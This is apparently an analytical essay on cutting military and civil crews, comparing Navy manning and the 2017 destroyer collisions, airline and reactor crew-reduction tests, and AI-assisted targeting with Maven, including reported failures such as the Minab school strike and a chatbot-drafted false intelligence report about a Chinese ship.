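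Smaller crews still had to do the work of the missing sailors. A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty 108 hours a week instead of the planned 81, and did 90 hours of productive work instead of 70, according to Pendleton. That left 60 hours a week, or about eight and a half a day, for sleep and everything else.

### The collisions of 2017

Two destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017, and 17 sailors died. Seven died when the USS *Fitzgerald* and the container ship *Crystal* collided in June, and ten died when the USS *John S. McCain* and the tanker *Alnic MC* collided near Singapore on August 21.

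The Navy concluded that the *Fitzgerald* collision was avoidable and resulted from many small errors. According to the Navy summary in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), officers on watch did not keep proper track of nearby ships, and the ship's most senior leaders were not on the bridge when their experience would have helped. Their absence was a matter of who was on the bridge more than of how many people the ship had.

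The *McCain* had a full bridge team of 14, including the captain, and a crew of 280, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*. As the ship entered one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, the team moved some of the controls from one console to another. The helmsman then believed that he had lost the steering. The steering worked throughout, but someone had accidentally transferred it to another console, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision*. The port and starboard throttles were also set differently, which helped turn the ship to the left. The collision followed within three minutes of the turn, according to the *Final Report* by Singapore's Ministry of Transport.

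As a safeguard against such a mistake, two people normally had to act before steering could pass from one console to another, much as two officers must act to launch a missile. But according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*, the crew was running the system in a backup mode that removed this requirement, so one person could transfer the steering unintentionally, no matter how many others were on the bridge.

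The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the errors more likely, and that the written instructions did not explain how to transfer control. It also blamed poor training and the Navy's weak oversight. Professional Mariner reported that the Navy decided in 2019 to replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

Crew size is linked to the collisions mainly through fatigue. According to NTSB findings summarised in GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), members of both bridge teams had slept little or not at all the night before, and the Navy had no program to make sure they rested. The Navy's own reviews named overwork and fatigue among the contributing causes. Short crews add to both, but so do long deployments and badly planned watches. GAO's April 2024 audit, *Navy Readiness*, states that crew shortages contributed to the collisions. That is plausible,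 but it goes further than the NTSB's main findings on the *McCain*, which concerned training, procedures, oversight and the controls.

Poor training also had causes besides crew size. Pendleton told the Senate that cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had no dedicated training periods in their schedules, and that 37 percent of their crews' warfare certifications had expired by June 2017. Adding sailors without changing the schedule might have reduced fatigue without improving training.

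The tanker's bridge had fewer people than its owner's rules required, but the NTSB found that extra watchkeepers would probably not have changed the outcome, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

### Putting sailors back

After the collisions, the Navy measured its sailors' work again, this time including work in port. It raised the required crew by 32 people, or about 10 percent, for each Arleigh Burke destroyer, by 27 for each cruiser, and by 23 for each ship in one class of amphibious transports.

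The Navy did not find enough money or sailors to meet these requirements. GAO found that the average shortfall in enlisted crews grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020, partly because the requirements had risen. Until 2021, the Navy's internal reports compared crews with the number of funded posts rather than the number required, which made the shortages look smaller.

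Officers were still short of sleep even with better watch schedules. In a 2020 GAO survey, most officers had schedules designed to let them sleep at the same time every day, but only an estimated 14 percent got at least seven hours' sleep a day on their latest deployment, and 67 percent got five or less. The estimates are based on answers from 143 officers, but a larger Navy survey that year had a similar result, an average of 5.4 hours.

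Another audit, GAO's *Navy Readiness* (September 2024), found that the Navy still left required posts empty and that some assigned sailors were unavailable or poorly trained. In GAO's survey, 63 percent of the executive officers who responded said that repairs at sea were moderately to extremely difficult with the sailors they had. One sailor quoted in Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024) said that the most capable people became "tired of taking up the slack" and left for better-paid civilian work.

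### Smaller crews that worked

Other navies have cut crews with more success. Britain's Type 23 and the Netherlands' M-class frigates needed 30 to 40 percent fewer people than the ships before them, according to GAO. Their designers decided early on which tasks to give to people, software or machinery. The US Navy, by contrast, applied optimal manning to ships designed for larger crews. The frigates show that large reductions are possible, although crew sizes alone do not show that the ships were equally safe or cheap to maintain.

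The US Navy had also tested commercial automation on a cruiser in an experiment called Smart Ship, using computers to help with navigation, radar plotting and control of the ship. The Navy judged that they reduced the crew's workload and improved its readiness for combat. The *McCain*'s touch screens were also computerised bridge controls, so the difference in outcome probably lies in the design of the controls and the training of their users.

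The largest reduction came with little new technology. Two older classes of supply ship had crews of 435 and 508 when Navy sailors ran them, and between 182 and 215 after the Navy turned them over to its civilian-crewed transport service. Their replacement, which GAO reviewed in 2003, added automated stock records and other labour-saving equipment, but its planned crew of 172 was only slightly smaller.

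The civilian crews kept fewer watches and organised maintenance differently. They were also more experienced, with an average age of 46, compared with 29 in the Navy. Supply ships don't have to fight, so the Navy could not have copied the whole arrangement on a destroyer, but it could have tried to run its warships with fewer, more experienced sailors. Instead, it cut crews and classroom training in the same few years.

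## Airline cockpits and reactor control rooms: proof before a crew is cut

The US Navy cut its crews first and fully measured their work years later. Aviation and nuclear regulators instead require a company that wants a smaller crew to show beforehand that it would be safe. Airline pilots and reactor operators don't fight an enemy or decide to kill anyone, so their crew sizes are a poor guide to how many people a military post needs, but the way regulators test a proposed crew is more useful.

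### From three people in the cockpit to two

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the fuel, engines, electrical power and hydraulics from a separate panel. Until 1965, American rules required an engineer on airliners above a certain weight. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, in which manufacturers must show that the proposed crew can do all the work. Manufacturers later automated most of the engineer's panel. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that the new generation of jets did not need a third crew member for safety. The long-range Boeing 747-400 entered service in 1989 with two pilots and no engineer.

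Machines took over most of the flight engineer's work, and two pilots remained to check each other. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one is harder to justify because it also removes that check.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Long flights carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots these flights need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". A more distant idea, "single-pilot operations", would leave one pilot in charge for the whole flight. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether these arrangements could be as safe as two pilots.

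The most informative trial took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). Nine captains left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. When the lone pilot called for help, the captain returned about two minutes later but could only observe and be briefed until fifteen minutes after the call. This rule allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, although the captains had not actually slept.

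In one scenario, a passenger fell ill near Portugal, and the cabin crew gave four reports in 25 minutes. Four of the nine lone pilots summoned the captain after the first or second report. The other five waited until the fourth, when a doctor demanded an immediate landing. One of them headed for Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport, and realized this only when reviewing the decision with the captain. The returning captain of another crew also chose Lisbon at first, so a second person was not a perfect safeguard.

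In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed. Three lone pilots rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10, while another rated it close to zero. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a second alarm sounded. Six of the nine captains broke the fifteen-minute rule by helping early.

Every crew flew both scenarios with one pilot away, so the trial cannot show whether two pilots would have made fewer mistakes. It shows that a smaller crew can change who decides. The captain is responsible for the safety of the flight, but three lone pilots chose to divert before the captain had returned. One first officer objected afterwards that "the diversion decision is not a SFO [senior first officer] decision". An airline could formally give the lone pilot that authority or require them to wait for the captain, which would delay the decision in an emergency.

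*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a second trial, which tested real sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers planned to use ten crews but could recruit only five, too few for statistical tests. Two crews completed a rest period of two and a half hours. The researchers interrupted the other three after 67 minutes with news of a closed airport, and simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

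The interrupted crews pressed the fire button about as quickly as the others, after 1.0 minutes on average compared with 0.9. They took longer to clear the fire warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, mainly because one crew took 11 minutes. Clearing the warning was not urgent. In one interrupted crew, the pilot who had just woken did not feel fit to act, so the other pilot did both jobs.

The pilots who were supposed to stay awake may have been the greater risk, since four of the five reported high fatigue and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The trial probably exaggerated this problem, because the pilots had slept only about three and a half hours beforehand and could not drink coffee during the flight.

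### Why EASA was not convinced

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined more than twenty situations, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. Much of the second pilot's contribution is attention. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacity. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew to check on the pilot, and even if a crew member checked every fifteen minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as in the simulation.

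The second pilot also catches slips and bad decisions. Zon and Roelen thought that aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but found no substitute for the second pilot's other checks. Even a good system for handling emergencies might not help the resting pilot. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, that pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat for two and a half hours, which is slightly longer than healthy pilots go between trips to the toilet.

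Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that the smaller crew would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. But the people proposing the cut had to prove it was safe, so missing evidence counted against them. The financial case was also unproven. Zon and Roelen expected new costs for equipment and training, and no clear savings unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. For flights with only one pilot aboard, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, made only a first assessment of the risks.

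EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots before anyone considers removing one. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). None of the twelve new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns smaller airline crews.

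A regulator can withdraw permission for a smaller crew long after granting it. In 2026 the FAA ended an exemption that had let one pilot fly several Cessna Citation business jets, and required two pilots from September 29 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption was 40 years old, and its end affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

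### Three operators for twelve reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum crew sizes based on the number of reactors and control rooms. One running reactor needs at least two senior operators, who can direct others, and two ordinary operators. Two running reactors that share a control room need at least two senior operators and three ordinary ones. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC also required a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the operators understand what is happening during an accident.

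A company can ask for an exemption from these numbers. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) sets out how NRC staff should judge the request. The company lists the tasks involved in running the plant, normally and in emergencies, and assigns each one to a person or a machine. It groups the human tasks into jobs and proposes a crew to do them. It then picks the scenarios that would strain this crew most and runs trained crews through them in a simulator. Observers measure errors, workload and the time each action takes.

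NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, used this approach for a plant with up to twelve reactor modules run from a single control room. The NRC's staffing table has no entry for so many reactors in one room. NuScale originally planned for six operators, and a member of the NRC's advisory committee said at one meeting that many colleagues had found the division of work among the six confusing. In 2020 NuScale proposed three licensed operators and no shift technical advisor, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report*. Each operator would be responsible for four modules on average, instead of two.

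NuScale gave three reasons for dropping the advisor, according to an NRC staff paper. The control room had better displays, the plant relied less on operators' actions, and the industry had raised the qualifications of shift managers and senior operators since Three Mile Island. NuScale tested the smaller crew and sent the NRC a revised report on the results in December 2020. The NRC's advisory committee, which had seen a demonstration of the simulator in 2019, judged two senior operators and one ordinary operator adequate for safe operation. The NRC issued the approved version of the plan in June 2021.

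The test results satisfied the regulator, but the approval does not show how much margin the crews had. NuScale (2020) asked the NRC to withhold the full test report from the public because it contained proprietary information.

NuScale lists the same staffing plan for its later US460 design. Because the control room design was not yet complete, the NRC's review relies partly on further checks, beyond the simulator test, that operators can keep the finished plant safe. In March 2026 the agency issued *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791*, which adapts the 2005 method to reactors licensed under a new set of rules.

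NuScale's case gives limited support for replacing officers with an AI adviser. The company could remove people partly because its reactors left them less to do. An AI adviser can summarise a missile warning, but it cannot delay the missile or lower the stakes. In addition, the post NuScale removed was an adviser's, and part of the justification was that the remaining people were better qualified. The Army did the opposite with Patriot, cutting its crews' training as it came to trust the machine.

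### A test for a military post

Suppose three officers staff an early-warning post, and a commander proposes cutting the crew to two and adding an AI adviser to summarise sensor data. Under the NRC's method, testers would first list the officers' tasks, including rare ones and those that no manual mentions. The Navy's failure to count work in port shows how easily planners can miss some. Testers should also mark any task meant to prevent unauthorised acts, like turning the second key in a missile launch center, because simulator tests cannot show that an officer is safe to leave alone.

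The testers would then compare three arrangements: three officers without the adviser, three with it, and two with it. If they tested only the first and last, the benefit of a good adviser could mask the harm of cutting an officer. Two officers with the adviser might do as well as three do now, but worse than three with it. The commander would then be giving up a possible gain in safety to save one post, which may be reasonable, but the commander should know about the trade-off.

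Each arrangement would go through four kinds of trouble.

| Trouble | What the testers do | What counts against the smaller crew |
|---|---|---|
| Failed adviser | Switch it off during an alarm | It cannot assess the original sensor data in time |
| Wrong but confident adviser | Make it report a false attack, or dismiss a real one | It accepts the error more often than three officers do |
| Lost crew member | Remove one officer, or have one act confused | The other does not notice, or cannot finish the essential tasks |
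| Overload | Add tracks, calls and faults until the crew falls behind | It falls behind under a load that three officers can handle |

To imitate a common-cause failure, testers should switch off the adviser at several connected posts at the same time. Otherwise a crew could pass the test by phoning a neighbouring post where the adviser still works.

For AI, the most important case to test is an adviser that is confident but wrong, and the European trials did not include one. Several pilots in the A350 trial asked for software that would recommend an airport. If such software had used old weather data, it might have recommended Lisbon to a pilot who was already making that mistake. In the military test, the adviser would have to be right most of the time, because officers would soon learn to ignore one that was wrong in half the runs. The officers must not know which runs contain an error.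 The testers should also count how often the officers reject correct advice.

Losing one of two officers leaves nobody to check the other. A colleague resting nearby may not be able to help in time. Zon and Roelen cite research in which sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes, and a long-range missile arrives in about 30. The pilots who woke before the engine fire did better than that figure suggests, but they were following a checklist, and judging an ambiguous warning probably takes more thought.

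The load in the overload test should rise gradually, because a fixed level would show whether the crew passed but not how close it was to failing. Testers should also record when the officers ask for help. Five of the nine lone pilots waited until the situation was urgent before asking, and junior officers may be just as reluctant to wake a general. Pilots in the trial wanted clear criteria for calling the captain, and a military post could set similar criteria, such as a certain number of unexplained tracks.

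The test would need far more runs than the European trials. If a crew fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After nine perfect runs, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 28 percent, because

(1 − 0.283)⁹ ≈ 0.05.

The testers would need 299 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 percent. A simulator could provide that many, but they would have to use many different crews, because a few crews would learn the scenarios. No practical number of runs could establish a failure rate of one in a million.

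### What an enemy changes

The civil procedures transfer well where they concern ordinary human limits, because officers get tired, ill and overloaded just as pilots do. The armed forces could also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the cut and, as EASA intends, prove the technology with a full crew first. They would need somebody independent to judge the results, because a service that hopes to save money on officers has a reason to choose easy scenarios. Approval should apply only to the software version used in the test, and should lapse when an update could change how the adviser fails.

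Civil estimates of how often troubles coincide do not transfer to military systems. If an adviser fails in one hour out of a thousand, and an officer independently falls ill in one hour out of a thousand, both happen in one hour out of a million. A civil regulator might reasonably treat that combination as remote. But an enemy who can hack the adviser may do so just as a salvo overloads the crew. Military testers should therefore combine the four troubles and let a team playing the enemy choose the moment, though the real enemy may still think of something the team did not.

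Civil crews also usually have a safer option when they are unsure. A pilot can divert to another airport, and an operator can shut down a reactor. Both options cost money, but few people object to an unnecessary landing. An early-warning officer has no such option, because reporting a false attack and dismissing a real one could both be disastrous. The armed forces would have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one real attack, and they could not settle that with a simulator.

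The test also cannot determine who should have the authority to use force, because that depends partly on law and on who will answer for the deaths.

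## Targeting staffs using Maven, and two failures in the Iran war

Civil regulators ask for proof before a company cuts a crew. The best-known claim that AI can shrink a military staff comes from army exercises in which about 20 people using a program called the Maven Smart System reportedly matched a 2003 American targeting cell of more than 2,000. The United States used Maven heavily in its 2026 war against Iran. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school. Later that spring, a false intelligence report written with a chatbot's help nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

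### What Maven does and what people do

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones and satellites were recording far more than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The project's main software, the Maven Smart System, puts images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and staff can choose a target and order a strike from the same screen. The system had about 80,000 users in 2026, if the growth figures from Palantir, its main contractor, are right.

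*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army developed the system. The table combines that account with one from CSIS and follows the six steps of a conventional strike.

| Step | Maven | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in drone and satellite images | Analysts accept or reject the marks |
| Fix | Shows all the intelligence about a place on one map | Analysts establish what the object is and whether it is a lawful target |
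| Track | Updates the map and looks for patterns over time | Analysts decide what to keep watching |
| Target | Ranks the weapons that could strike, by time, distance and fuel | A commander decides whether to strike, and with what |
| Engage | Passes the order to a unit | A crew fires |
| Assess | Shows new images and stores damage reports | Analysts judge the damage |

Staff used to do this with eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

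Language models, a later addition, answer analysts' questions, search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work in the Iran war, which began the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

Maven is an AI adviser with no authority to fire, and the person who orders the strike is in the loop. But it advises several people who are supposed to check one another. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A military lawyer who starts from that draft may be checking the target against the same data that put it on the list.

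### Twenty people and two thousand

The staffing claim comes from Probasco, who interviewed members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, picking out the lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to units. The exercises started as simple simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

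Probasco writes that the corps performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The corps did so with roughly 20 people. CSIS later quoted the passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

The comparison does not define performance, which could mean the number of targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct. The measure was probably speed or volume, because General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps early in the project, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison includes no error rate for either staff, so one could have matched the other's speed while making more mistakes.

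The two staffs probably did not do the same work either. The 2003 cell faced a real enemy who hid and moved among civilians, and it had to work day and night for weeks. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes at least 40 people, plus cover for illness. Probasco also says that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff members, which may mean that most of them supported the cell from outside. If the figure covers a whole air headquarters, many of those people were planning ordinary bombing, refuelling and rescue missions, and an air force would still need them even if Maven found every target.

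The count of 20 leaves out the people who keep Maven working. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop it. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers consulted the developers, who improved it. Similarly, the small crew of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship depended on a growing staff ashore.

Even so, a large saving is plausible. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Suppose that this was true of a staff of 2,000, and that software took over all the gathering. The analysis that remained would need

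2,000 × 0.03 = 60 people.

Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but they suggest that most of the saving could come from connecting databases. The Army could then cut the people who fetch data without anybody spending less time on judgment. But the last part of the reduction, from 60 people to 20, would require people to spend less time thinking about each target, or AI to do some of the thinking.

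The Army could test whether a smaller staff makes more mistakes by giving the same set of targets to a staff of 20 and a staff of 60, both using Maven. The set would include some schools and clinics that look like military buildings. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but showing that would require counting the mistakes.

### How long each decision gets

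In 2024 a targeting officer in the 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that one person could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Army leaders hope for much more. According to Probasco, they want units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people share the work equally, each decision gets

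20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds.

This is generous, because it assumes that all 20 people do nothing but decide, and that each works alone.

| Arrangement | Decisions per hour | People deciding | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer without Maven | 30 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| One officer with Maven | 80 | 1 | 45 seconds |
| Army's goal, everyone decides alone | 1,000 | 20 | 72 seconds |
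| Army's goal, two people review each target | 1,000 | 20 | 36 seconds each |
| Army's goal, only five people may approve | 1,000 | 5 | 18 seconds |
| Army's goal with the larger staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 hours |

Forty-five seconds may be enough to confirm that a box on the screen contains a tank in an empty desert. It is not enough to find out how old an image is, search public records for the building and call somebody who knows the town. Suppose that such a check takes ten minutes. A thousand decisions an hour would then need about 167 people. If only one target in ten needed the long check and the rest took 45 seconds, the number would fall to

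(100 × 10 + 900 × 0.75) ÷ 60 ≈ 28 people.

So Maven could well allow a staff far smaller than 2,000. Whether it should be 20, 28 or 167 people depends on how carefully people check, which the staffing claim does not cover.

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. An official quoted by Defense One (2026) put Central Command's later rate at about 1,000 "fires" a day, or one every 86 seconds. These totals do not by themselves show that anyone is rushing, because several commanders can approve strikes at the same time, and staffs often prepare the targets for the first day of a war months or years ahead.

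### Lavender

The shortest review times in public reporting come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were mistakes.

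The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did. They conflict less over the human review than they seem to, because officers can skip an independent examination that their army's rules require. If the officers are right, their check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian, so it would have removed few of the errors. An American officer with 45 seconds has more than twice as long as those officers did, and a tank is easier to recognise in a picture than membership in an armed group. But the extra time helps only if the officer uses it to examine evidence that could show the machine is wrong.

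### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, American forces attacked a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, an Iranian town about 15 miles inland from the Strait of Hormuz. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school next to the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them aged 7 to 12. It reports at least 165 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

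By July, when AP (2026) reconstructed the strike, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and the administration had not directly accepted blame. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with two sources of its own.

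| Date | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2019 | An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the official target database |
| Before the war | Staff review the site several times, but nobody updates the database |
| February 28, 2026 | Central Command uses the old data, and the school is hit |

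CNN's sources, cited in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, said the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the outdated information and Central Command used it to create the coordinates. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

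Many people had a chance to find the mistake. Investigators were looking at the DIA, Central Command and the agency that supplies satellite images, and the New York Times, as quoted by TRT World, wrote that "many officers" would have been responsible for verifying the data. American doctrine also offers a separate, optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

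This looks like the common-cause failure that threatened the early-warning posts, with the database as the shared source. Another reviewer would have helped only if that person had opened the tool containing the 2019 note, obtained a recent image or searched the internet. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

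Too little labour also went into keeping the target information current. Analysts could not update all of it before the attack began, according to CNN's reporting in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. The claim about 20 soldiers leaves out the people who keep a target list accurate, although those soldiers would depend on them.

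The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take them. In November, legal scholars were still examining whether the strike had broken that law (Amann and Dannenbaum, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, 2026).

### What part Maven played

Maven's general role in the first day's strikes is fairly well established. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that it generated hundreds of coordinates in 24 hours. But no published finding shows that Maven proposed the school as a target or produced the coordinates for it. American officials have examined the possibility, and Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, said AI's failure to recognise the school could not be ruled out.

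Semafor's sources blame people, and the article argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. That is reasonable if the program has been instructed to compare the target list with recent images and public records, but a program that uses the list without checking it will repeat the mistake. If Maven made this comparison before the strike, the comparison did not prevent the mistake.

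Faster targeting also makes errors from out-of-date records more frequent. Suppose such records put one wrong building among every 500 targets (an invented rate). A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong building about once every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about two a day, even though each check is as good as before. To keep the daily number of mistakes constant, the force would have to reduce the error rate to one in 5,000.

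Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag odd cases for a person to review. If the program flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets and each took ten minutes to settle, the reviews would take a little over eight hours, or about one person's shift. A person would still have to settle the flagged cases, since public maps contain mistakes and an enemy could try to protect a base by listing a school there.

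The Pentagon later announced an initiative for AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a move in this direction. In a March 9 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg also made Maven a permanent program with its own place in the budget and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's AI office. According to CSIS, Feinberg justified this by citing the need to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. This is a reason to rely more on Maven, but it does not by itself correct the records Maven displays.

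### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advised commanders on how to avoid killing civilians. One former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of the administration's staff reductions, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had advised the center on precision warfare, as saying that nobody had checked whether the site was still a military target or whether civilians were there.

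The database was already wrong in 2019, so the cuts did not create the error, but they may have removed people who would have caught it in 2026. To show that, an inquiry would have to establish that those people used to check targets of this kind and would have consulted sources other than the database. Neither point is publicly known. Staff reviewed the site over a period of years without correcting the record, which suggests that a larger office might have missed the error too, at least if its members worked from the same record.

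Secrecy can reduce the number of people who check a target, even if no posts are cut. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon and Central Command had begun to restrict planning details that the services used to share widely. One source, quoted by KEYT, complained that people kept apart cannot "cover each other's weaknesses". The complaint is not specifically about Minab, but an officer from another service who had seen the 2019 note, or who knew the town, could not have objected to a target they were not allowed to see.

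### The Chinese ship

The second failure began with AI-drafted intelligence of the kind Shanahan had warned about in 2025. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case on September 18 in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like an ordinary intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN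 Reports*).

American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding.

All of this depends on anonymous sources, and some parts are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the paragraphs where CNN says how many people confirmed each claim.

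| Claim | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
| Military aircraft were in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not say where it was going. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own, and nothing in the reporting connects it to Maven.

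The preparations for boarding are therefore fairly credible, but the danger of war is one person's judgment. The boarding would have been based on a false accusation about nuclear weapons, and China might have responded by protesting, seizing an American ship, or using force.

People were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report. Other people read it and planned an operation, and a boarding party stood ready to carry it out. The operation still almost went ahead because of the error, since the later readers could see the conclusion but not how the analyst had reached it. The analyst had no authority to order the use of force, but in effect held a critical post.

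The officials who stopped the operation went back to the evidence, which nobody had done for the school. They had time to do this because a cargo ship is slow and easy to follow. A crew with a minute to decide about a missile could not have investigated how an analyst wrote a report.

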